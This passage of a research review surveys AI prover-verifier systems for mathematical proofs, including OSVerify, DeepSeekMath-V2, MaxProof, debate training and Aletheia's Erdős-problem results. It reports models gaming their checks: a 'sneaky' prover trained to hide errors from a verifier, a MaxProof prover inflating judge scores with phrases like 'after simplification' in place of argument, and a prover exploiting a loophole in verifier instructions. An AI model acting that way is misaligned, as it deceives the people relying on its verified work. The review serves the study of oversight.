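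In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) build this priority into OSVerify, the system that found the number theory error that twelve rounds of AI review had missed. They first limit the share of valid proofs that the verifier may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, they try to make it reject as many invalid proofs as possible, so that experts don't have to read them.

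OSVerify separates looking for errors from assessing them:

1. One model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter.
2. A second step takes each alleged error with the full proof and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times.
3. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any single objection receives.
4. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

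A comparison on First Proof solutions supports the idea that judging a specific objection takes less skill than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues found that the same model ranked a bad proof as more suspect than a good one 68% of the time, and a bad objection as more suspect than a good one 90% of the time.

They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems beyond a verifier's own ability. With at most 5% of valid proofs lost, gpt-oss-120b rejected the following shares of invalid ones:

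| Proofs | Vote among 16 whole-proof readings | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (recent competitions) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% |

The advantage on the First Proof solutions remained when both methods used the same number of tokens. Training the second step on labelled errors raised the First Proof figure further, to 62.3%. However, Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring, so the method could reject more than 5% of valid proofs in a new set.

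With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections. This shows that the method finds real errors in research papers, but not how many it misses.

### What strictness costs when valid proofs are rare

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 candidate proofs, 100 of them valid, OSVerify would pass 95 valid proofs and 798 invalid ones if it performed as it did on the First Proof solutions. Experts would then read about nine proofs for each valid one they found. With the simple vote, they would read about 14.

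At the error rates of AEGIS-D, the same pool would yield 64 valid proofs and 42 invalid ones. That leaves far fewer proofs to read, but 36 valid ones would be lost. Only 60% of the accepted proofs would be correct, compared with 92.5% in the experiment, because correct answers made up 30% of the test set and only 5% of this pool. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the candidates are correct. The two systems were tested on different material, so these results don't show which is better.

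False objections can also damage the prover's work. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that models in group discussions often change from a right answer to a wrong one after reading another model's reasoning. Accuracy could fall over time even when the stronger models were in the majority. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did better when each reviewed only its own answer than when they held a discussion. Neither experiment used a verifier with a defined role, but if a prover gave in as easily as these models did, an over-strict verifier could turn correct proofs into incorrect ones, which is worse than refusing them.

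### Questions answered from the solution

A verifier that questions a prover has to rely on replies from the model it is checking. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a setup with more trustworthy replies. It reversed the usual roles, so the model trying to solve the problem asks the questions and a second model, which has the reference solution, answers "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The questioner has 20 turns, including any it spends submitting an answer.

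When allowed to ask questions, Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% of 52 hard mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini solved 73.1% and Kimi-k2 solved 34.6%. Accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower when the models spent a similar number of tokens on separate attempts without questions. That comparison favours questioning, since every reply gives the model information from the solution. The differences between models are more informative because all of them could ask the same number of questions, yet reliable replies helped some much more than others.

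One exchange shows both the strength and the weakness of testing a claim by asking questions. The problem starts with a list of n different integers, where n is odd. Each day, the player replaces two of the numbers, x and y, with x + y and −x − y. The task is to count the lists that can't become all zeros in n days. The model's question was whether, for n = 3, the list must contain a zero to succeed, and the reply was no. The list 1, −1, 2 is a counterexample, because it can become 0, 0, 2 on the first day, 0, 2, −2 on the second, and all zeros on the third.

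The model next asked whether a list can reach zero exactly when it contains a zero or a pair of opposite numbers. The reply was yes. The model counted the remaining lists and submitted the right formula without proving the rule. The small case had eliminated a wrong idea, but the model relied on the reply instead of proving the hardest part. A mathematician working on an open problem has no source of such answers. If a prover had answered only "yes" to that question, the verifier would have had to ask why.

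### Errors caught and errors missed

None of these experiments includes a count of results by type of error, so the following list gives examples from individual cases and does not show how often such cases occur.

| Error | Outcome | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False formula | Caught | The verifier rejected the doubling rule for infinite spaces in nine of ten runs, after writing out the steps | *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* |
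| Failed small case | Caught | A question about n = 3 eliminated a wrong rule, with a reply based on the solution | Yue and colleagues |
| Missing case | Caught | A critic pointed out impossible totals that a program about trees failed to reject | Elasky and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar theorem misquoted | Missed | All whole-proof readings passed the same doubling rule | *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* |
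| Misread statement | Missed | Questions with two possible readings passed a model's check for ambiguity, and human experts found them later | Cheng and colleagues |
| Error shared by both models | Missed | Four wrong answers had the support of all eight Sonnet samples, and Haiku accepted them too | Sedoc and colleagues |
| Error nobody raises | Missed | For about 15% of invalid competition proofs, the search produced no objection that justified rejection | Nie and colleagues |

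The first and fourth rows concern the same error. The model was able to flag the doubling rule as doubtful, but it did so only when it had to state the rule separately and find support for it. So for misquoted theorems, the checking method can matter as much as the choice of model.

Missing cases are harder to catch than the table suggests. In a problem that Cheng and colleagues describe, someone colours the corners of a regular 12-gon green or purple at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every purple corner to a place that was green. Gemini 3 Pro handled up to four purple corners correctly but went wrong at five, and gave a final answer of 2,685 instead of 2,595. A program that tries all 4,096 colourings finds the error immediately, but the wrong number doesn't look suspicious, so a verifier reading the argument has to pick out the one case that fails.

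A misread statement can be even harder to detect from the exchange alone. If the prover and verifier both work from the wrong reading, every step may follow correctly and every challenge may receive a good answer. *QED* includes a word-by-word comparison with the original problem to prevent this.

The usual advice for reducing errors shared by the prover and verifier is to take the verifier from a different company. The Gemini runs test this only in a limited way. Flash-Lite, from the same family as the prover, accepted 3 of 11 wrong answers, and GPT-5.5-pro accepted 4 of 14, so the change made no visible difference to false acceptances. Flash-Lite withheld 42% of right answers, and GPT-5.5-pro withheld 22%. But GPT-5.5-pro is also a much stronger model, and its prover had up to six attempts, so the runs can't show what the change of family contributed.

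## Training models as provers and verifiers

The provers in those experiments were not trained to satisfy the verifiers that questioned them. However, a prover rewarded during training whenever the verifier accepts its proof can learn the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts a proof whose hard step reads "it can be shown that", training makes similar text more likely in later proofs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces every accepted proof, sound or not. Training the verifier too can correct these weaknesses, but only if it learns which accepted proofs were wrong.

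### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its solutions became accurate but hard to follow, and late in training they were largely unintelligible but still ended in the right number. As training continued, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less reliable at telling good solutions from bad ones.

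To keep the solutions readable, the researchers alternated between two stages. In the first, they used known answers to train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the second, they trained a larger prover to play either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Each new verifier trained on solutions from earlier provers, including incorrect ones that had fooled previous verifiers.

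Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. After the first round, no attack found within 8,000 training steps fooled a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Contractors found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge, but this prover remained less accurate than the one trained on answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

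The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while a later one might only translate a single sentence into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of these errors as training went on, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method makes honest solutions easier to check, but it also produces a model that is good at hiding errors.

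The relative size of the two models mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, later systems in which one model plays every role warrant caution.

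Training went worse when the reward put whether a prover was right or wrong ahead of how convincing it was. This was probably because the two provers developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier only read and scored a finished solution. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained verifiers that could question the prover over several rounds. They proved that sound and complete protocols correspond to approximate equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the verifier is scored on its worst-case performance. Ordinary training improves average performance instead, so it may not reach these equilibria.

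The first test was to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices are the same apart from their labels. A verifier can point to a vertex in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. Verifiers that received just one message did not improve, because they could not ask questions.

In the second test, which was closer to real use, GPT-4o defended Python programs and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether they were correct. Half the programs contained a deliberately inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Questioning one prover, or two provers that couldn't communicate, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

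Part of that gain may reflect a badly trained baseline. The researchers trained the models on exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. This makes a strict verifier stricter. If it accepts 30% of correct programs and rejects 90% of faulty ones, with equal numbers of each, three quarters of its right verdicts are rejections, so it learns from data in which most programs are faulty. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verdicts with the true labels during training, the verifier working alone became much more accurate.

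### Teaching a verifier to grade proofs

All these models are now out of date, and their tasks had answers or tests that a program could check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, moved to written proofs in November 2025. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to list the faults it found and predict the grade. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's.

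Under this scheme, if the expert had given a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave it 0.5 earned the full reward, even if the fault it described did not exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade them. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with an invented fault earned nothing.

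On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reports that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician would not. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. In their experiments, reinforcement learning improved verifiers' scores at judging proofs but did not raise the share of accepted solutions that had the right final answer. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

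### Rewarding the prover for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues next trained the prover, using the verifier's grade as its reward. Like the models in earlier experiments, it tended to approve its own proofs, even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the prover attach its own grade and critique to each proof. The verifier's grade for the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%.

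The table shows how the reward for a flawed proof depends on the prover's self-assessment and on whether the verifier detects the flaw. These rewards apply if the meta-verifier fully approves any self-assessment that agrees with the verifier's assessment.

| | Verifier finds the flaw | Verifier misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prover calls the proof perfect | 0 | 1 |
| Prover admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |

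Admitting the flaw raises the prover's reward by 0.24 if the verifier finds the flaw and lowers it by 0.24 if the verifier doesn't. Admitting it therefore raises the expected reward only when the verifier would find the flaw more than half the time. In effect, the prover earns this part of its reward by predicting the verifier's verdict, which is the same as being honest only where the verifier is usually right. For errors that the verifier rarely notices, a confident false claim earns more on average than an admission.

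As the proofs improved, grading them by hand took too long. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two training rounds, and its grades agreed well with experts' grades in spot checks. But a proof with an error that the verifier misses every time enters the training data as a perfect proof and trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

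For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and examined each 64 times, producing 4,096 reports before the first revision. In each round, it used the reports to revise the 64 best proofs, producing 512 new versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 examinations or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 examinations, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own work. Its self-assessment therefore seems to have been reliable at competition level, even though the same model wrote and checked the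 proofs.

### When the prover learns to please the judge

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the company MiniMax that went wrong, and a second one designed to avoid the same failure. In the first run, one judge model scored each proof against a marking scheme. The scores rose for several hundred steps, but the proofs nearly tripled in length, and most came to share the same headings and a "Verification" section. At the difficult points, the prover increasingly wrote phrases such as "after simplification" instead of an argument.

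MiniMax's blog post *MaxProof* reports the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of proofs that the training judge scored high and an independent judge scored low. This share rose from 2.9% at the start of the run to 8.0% later. Of 30 proofs from late in the run with perfect training scores, the independent judge considered only five fully correct.

These figures are estimates, because the independent judge also made mistakes. One problem asked which whole numbers can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with whole numbers x and y greater than 1. The prover claimed that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written this way, and said that assuming otherwise leads to contradictions, without deriving one. The training judge gave the proof full marks. The independent judge rejected it and offered 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample. This counterexample is wrong, because the fraction equals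 8, and 9 can't be written this way. The prover's claim is still false, but it first fails at 225, which equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

Another of the four published cases is an IMO problem about moving coins between six boxes. The independent judge based its refutation on a quantity that it claimed never changes modulo 2011. A permitted first move changes it from 63 to 66, and the answer the judge called wrong is correct. Both proofs deserved rejection, since each left out its hardest step. But a prover that followed these objections would have changed statements that were already true.

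### Counting only the lowest score

For the second run, a program first gave zero to proofs with obvious defects, such as excessive length. A model then removed standard headings and openings so that judges would not reward them. Three judges scored each edited proof, two using a marking scheme and one looking for errors without one. The proof received the lowest of the three scores.

The aim was to make false acceptances rare, even if that meant rejecting many correct proofs. To see why this matters for training, suppose verifier A accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 60% of correct proofs and 0.5% of wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong proofs, A gives the right verdict 92.5% of the time and B about 80%. But if only 100 of the prover's 10,000 attempts at a hard problem are correct, A rewards 90 correct proofs and 495 wrong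 ones, so about 85% of the proofs the prover learns from are wrong. B rewards 60 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones.

The researchers used the graded proofs from this run to train a verifier that lists errors and a prover that repairs a proof using that list. They then combined both abilities in one model, M3. For each competition problem, M3 wrote 32 proofs and checked each four times, again counting the lowest score. In each of up to ten rounds, it took four promising proofs and wrote two new versions of each, one that repaired the listed errors and one that tried a different route. The search ended early only if two proofs had perfect scores, because a single perfect score could be a mistake. M3 then compared the best proofs in pairs to choose one.

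This search raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts confirmed that every chosen proof with full marks was complete and correct. The same trained model produced the scores with and without the search, so the gains are evidence for the search as a whole. Chen and colleagues did not train a comparable model on average scores instead of lowest ones, so they did not measure the benefit of using the lowest score in training. The printed verifier prompt also includes a place for a reference solution, although the description of the search mentions only the problem and the proof. If the contest runs used reference solutions, the gains would be weaker evidence that the search helps with problems nobody has solved.

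Harsh scoring had side effects. M3 learned to argue defensively, and on three fairly routine IMO problems it got full marks by working through long lists of cases without reaching the main idea. The proofs it submitted for these problems appeared only in the seventh or tenth round. A single unconvinced judge could also keep a nearly finished proof from getting full marks. On one USA olympiad problem, the best proof stayed at 6 out of 7 through all ten rounds because one judge thought a step needed more justification.

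The harsh rule did not apply to the last step, in which the model compares proofs directly. On another problem, the search had found a proof worth 6 points, but the model chose one worth 2, apparently because of its style, which the scoring was meant to exclude.

### Criticism that may be false

A trained verifier will still raise some false objections, so a prover also has to learn when to reject them. Wynn and colleagues found that models in group discussions often abandon correct answers. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of critic in training to reduce this tendency.

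The prover first solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points to the mistake without correcting it, and wins if the prover then corrects itself. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake, and wins if the prover gives up the right answer. The prover isn't told which critic it faces and has to decide whether to revise. It wins by ending with the right answer, and gets a higher reward if it had that answer from the start. All three train on their successes. For example, a misleading critique enters the training data only if it fools the prover more than 75% of the time.

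The gains were small. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 51.7% of 500 competition-style problems correctly, up from 49.4%, or about a dozen more problems. On easier word problems, it improved from 85.3% to 86.8%. The first round brought almost no improvement, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in the second to a misleading critic that had become harder to resist. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved from 55.4% to 57.6% on the competition-style problems in the first round, but fell back to 56.1% in the second.

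These scores measure how well the model solves problems on its own. Wang and colleagues also report that the trained model became better at finding wrong steps and correcting itself, which matters more for an exchange with a verifier.

The game judges the prover's work only by its final answer, which is a weakness when the goal is a proof. Suppose the prover reaches the right answer through an argument with a gap, and the misleading critic, while trying to invent a fault, happens to identify that gap. The prover then wins by ignoring a correct objection. Training on graded proofs would avoid this but would require grading the proofs.

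### A debate that did not train

In prover-estimator debate, the prover's opponent estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. There is a proof that a good estimator exists. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train both the prover and the estimator. They used questions about long reading passages and started both from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct, and a stronger commercial model judged the final sub-claims.

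The estimator trained after every batch of debates, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover trained after every fifth batch and received rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

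Guan and Hou conclude that gradient training may be unable to reach a game's equilibrium even when the incentives at that equilibrium are right. In their account, incoherent sub-claims are hard to judge, so the labels become noisy. Noisy labels prevent the estimator from improving, and the prover then gets no useful signal about which estimates to attack.

This is a plausible account of the failure, but the experiment doesn't support Guan and Hou's further claim that the problem is structural and not a matter of scale. Reaching a bad equilibrium would require the players to adapt to each other, and by the paper's own measure the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Very small models that can't split a claim sensibly would produce the same result under almost any rules. Guan and Hou acknowledge the limits on model size and debate depth, and say that their results don't refute the theory. They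 propose training the estimator on clean sub-claims with reliable labels before letting the two sides adapt to each other. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

### The 2018 hopes for self-play

Irving and colleagues hoped that a model playing against itself would face an opponent that improved as fast as it did. The prover-verifier game partly supports this hope, since each retrained verifier was harder to fool than the last. But that verifier was much smaller than the prover and was trained using the correct answers. A verifier the same size as the prover, which is closer to self-play, did not improve in the same way. The game with misleading critics gives weak support at best, because the second round made one model better and another worse.

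Their larger hope was that the honest debater would win even when the judge can't work out the answer and must rely on the debate alone. Almost none of these runs test this, because the rewards came from sources with more information than the debate revealed. These were an answer key for the word problems, a set of tests for the programs, a reference solution for MiniMax's proofs, and a stronger model for the reading questions. DeepSeek's last two training rounds came closer, since no human graded the proofs, but they built on a verifier trained on expert grades, and no opponent was rewarded for defending a false claim.

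The 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly. As the 2018 proposal would predict, a critic slowed the solver's progress in fooling a weaker judge, but did not stop it. No comparable run has yet used human judges or research-level proofs. For proofs, researchers could use mathematical statements for which they have a formal proof or a known counterexample, but train on the judge's verdicts alone. After training, they could use the withheld proofs and counterexamples to count how many false claims the prover gets accepted.

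## Use on research mathematics

Researchers who use these debates on real problems mostly don't train models for them. They make one commercially available model the prover and another the verifier, and let them alternate until the verifier has no objections left. These systems have solved olympiad problems and a few open ones. They have also produced many proofs that satisfied the verifier but were wrong, or were correct but answered a different question from the one posed.

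### Olympiad problems

In Huang and Yang's 2025 pipeline, the prover writes a solution and then improves it in a second call, because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft. The verifier then lists the faults, the prover revises, and the cycle repeats. When the verifier finds a gap, it records the gap and treats the step as true, so that it can check the rest of the proof in the same report. A run takes about 20 rounds, and a hard problem may need up to 100 runs.

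The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of three models. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and picked the best, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. On a competition for university students, outside evaluators found that the pipeline raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. Some of this gain may come from computing time alone, since the pipeline can make thousands of calls per problem.

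Huang and Yang wrote, from long experience with their verifier, that it seldom missed a critical error, but they gave no count. It turned out to miss a great many critical errors on harder problems.

### The cognitive well

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the pipeline on 30 olympiad-style problems chosen to challenge current models. On 28 of them, the pipeline produced a proof that its own verifier gave full marks on all five readings. A grader with a reference solution found most of these proofs completely wrong, and the pipeline scored only 24% overall. Five independent readings would rarely all miss the same error, so the verifier's readings can't have been close to independent.

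Dang and colleagues call this trap a cognitive well. The prover keeps revising until it reaches a wrong proof that both it and the verifier consider basically right. Each revision removes a fault the verifier noticed, so the remaining faults are the ones it misses. They also found that the prover had exploited a logical loophole in the verifier's instructions, so some of the 28 cases may reflect that particular prompt. A more ordinary failure is the cognitive plateau, where the verifier keeps finding real flaws that the prover can't repair. A plateau does less harm because the user can see that the problem is still unsolved.

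One system tests doubtful statements separately from the proofs that rely on them. It usually works on four solutions at once. If none gets full marks from three separate readings, a model identifies the unproven statements that the best attempts rely on. Fresh copies of the model try to prove each statement without seeing the surrounding proof, while other copies try to prove its negation. Anything they prove goes into a shared list for the next round of provers. One prover in each round works without the list, so that the whole group doesn't get stuck on the same approach.

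Suppose a proof mentions in passing that n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n ≥ 0. The first forty values are prime, and a verifier following the larger argument might accept the claim. A model told to disprove it would look for a counterexample and soon reach n = 40, which gives 1,681 = 41².

With Gemini 3.0 Pro, this system scored 67.1% on the 30 problems at about $31 per problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the older pipeline, it more than doubled that pipeline's score at roughly a tenth of the cost. Like the older pipeline, it can still accept a false proof, because the same model judges the proofs of the separate statements. But a short statement leaves fewer places where an error could go unnoticed, and if the system proved both a statement and its negation, the contradiction would show that one of the proofs was false.

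### Adding a final check in Lean

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) planned to catch wrong proofs with a formal check after the debate. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof. Another accepts or rejects it and explains any flaw, but is not allowed to suggest a repair. The debate lasts up to 15 rounds, and every turn uses a new copy so that earlier failures don't bias the next attempt. GPT-5 then translates an accepted proof into Lean. A person confirms that the premises and conclusion match the original theorem, and Lean checks the steps.

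The verifier accepted proofs of five of the six 2025 IMO problems after three to nine rounds. Le Duc and Liberti judged all five correct, but in the November 2025 version of their paper, only the proof of the third problem has a Lean certificate. GPT-5 was poor at translating its own proofs into Lean, so people had to write much of the code. The paper opens with a warning that readers should not yet treat any of its proofs as correct.

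Le Duc and Liberti also tried the system on 66 conjectures about cyclic numbers. A number n is cyclic if it has no common factor greater than 1 with φ(n), which counts the positive whole numbers below n that have no such factor in common with n. For example, φ(15) = 8, so 15 is cyclic. The system produced 17 proofs and three refutations, though another mathematician had already settled five of these 20 conjectures. Specialists have since found errors in some of the proofs that Le Duc and Liberti had believed were correct.

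One of the proofs the researchers now list as wrong has a Lean certificate. They don't explain this case, but a shortcut they describe could account for it. To save work, they told the program writing the Lean code to treat any step it could find on the web as an axiom, and Lean accepts axioms without proof. Alternatively, the formal proof may be valid even though the English one is not, since nobody compares the two line by line.

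### ProofCouncil on open problems

By July 2026, Schmitt and colleagues had tested ProofCouncil, their author-and-critic system, on research problems. The author model can also query three other models and request computations. In several cases, these computations produced counterexamples to claims in a draft.

ProofCouncil entered the second round of First Proof, in which systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems with no public solution. Referees judged six of its solutions correct with at most minor revisions, the best result of any participating team. It produced nothing for one problem because of technical failures. A single request per problem to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four of the other nine. ProofCouncil solved two more, but cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for the single request.

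The critic made mistakes in both directions. The referees considered one solution to the third problem correct up to minor revisions, but the critic rejected every version of it. On the eighth problem, it accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited papers did not establish. Schmitt and colleagues later gave this proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it called for major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproven. So the verifier can flag the right step and still accept the proof, because it underestimates how much is missing.

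Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, and received feedback on 21 outputs. Five were complete solutions, and two looked promising but needed checking. Eight made useful partial progress, four contained no errors but achieved little, and two solved an easier problem than the intended one. No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one in five claimed solutions were wrong, a sample of five would contain no wrong ones about a third of the time.

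One published result concerns a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He asked how few different results you can get if you take n different positive whole numbers and divide each one by its greatest common divisor with each number in the set. Earlier published bounds put the minimum between about n^(1/2) and n^(2/3), which for a million numbers means between 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. ProofCouncil proved that 1/2 is the right exponent. Human experts verified the proof, and a coding agent formalized its main parts in Lean. Two mathematicians had announced years earlier that 2/3 was not the best exponent, but Schmitt and colleagues know of no written proof.

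### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database of Erdős's questions listed as open. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia as a loop of a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of its answers:

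| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| New solutions, full or partial | 4 |

The verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers, but more than two thirds of the 200 that were graded were fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, so the study doesn't show how many of those were correct. The verifier did make the project manageable, since the team could not have read all 700. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas reduced the 212 answers to 27, and specialists then examined those closely.

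*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which Aletheia cited or rediscovered, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

The human graders also disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. In its solution to problem 1051, Aletheia justified an important deduction with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four graders accepted this, but the fifth objected that it was not rigorous. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues replaced the solution with one from another run. A verifier in a dialogue could have asked which theorem Aletheia meant and whether its conditions held.

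### Why questioning the steps does not reveal a misread problem

The remaining 50 technically correct answers addressed questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, often trivial ones. Most of the misreadings came from definitions. The database's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. For example, the convolution of two functions f and g at n can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs of positive whole numbers with a + b = n, or over all pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1 and n is 6, the additive version gives 5 and the multiplicative version gives 4. A theorem that is hard to prove for one version can be easy to prove for the other.

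A prover that chooses the wrong definition can still write a flawless proof. It can answer the verifier's questions about each step, because the steps are valid. The error is that the theorem, under that definition, isn't what its author wanted to know, and no step of the proof depends on that. The verifier has read the same wording and may well have understood it the same way. The word-by-word comparison in *QED* catches a prover that rewrites the theorem, but not one that keeps the wording and misinterprets it.

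A problem can be worded wrongly even in its original source. Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution to Erdős problem 75, which the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misworded the problem in that paper. One of Le Duc and Liberti's refutations has a related defect. It disproves a conjecture about cyclic numbers using one of finitely many exceptions, but a mathematician would want to know whether the conjecture holds for all large numbers, which the refutation leaves open.

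Wolz (2026), in *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs*, proposes settling how a statement should be read before anyone tries to prove it. The system would write out the statement with all its definitions, add small test cases that fail under common misreadings, and ask a person to confirm the result. For the convolution example, the value at n = 6 would be a suitable test. Wolz also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a proof that is suspiciously short, or that proves much more than asked, often solves a misstated problem.

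ProofCouncil's results are consistent with this advice. Mathematicians supplied its problems and could correct the wording beforehand, and a model checked that each statement was clear. Two of the 21 reviewed outputs were based on a misreading of the problem, compared with 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers. The models and problems also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the preparation helped. The two misreadings got past both the initial check and the critic, and Schmitt and colleagues say that catching them currently takes an expert who knows what the problem means.

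### What mathematicians report

Idrissi finds that objections from other models often save time, even though the models' errors are not independent. Idrissi worries most about an extra hypothesis that slips in, a construction that the model calls natural without checking the required compatibility, and a theorem used where it does not apply. A model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding it takes expertise. Idrissi also argues that people should keep auditing a system with a good record, since an update or a new subject could change its reliability.

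Liu uses an agent, Rethlas, that must quote every outside theorem in full, a rule meant to prevent bad citations. Liu describes a case where the rule led to one. A proof about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas cited a survey instead to avoid reproducing the book's text. The survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed. The book's version did support the step, so correcting the reference would have been enough.

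False acceptances do more damage when many provers build on one another's results. In Danus, a larger system that Liu helped develop, several provers add lemmas to a shared collection after a verifier approves them. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that this approval comes from a language model and is not a formal check. One run collected 3,157 approved lemmas over about five days, and the final proof used 499 of them. If one in a hundred lemmas were false, a proof of that size would contain about five false lemmas. Liu reports that Danus's verifier occasionally approved errors, which was one reason for developing the stricter OSVerify.

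### What Lean settles

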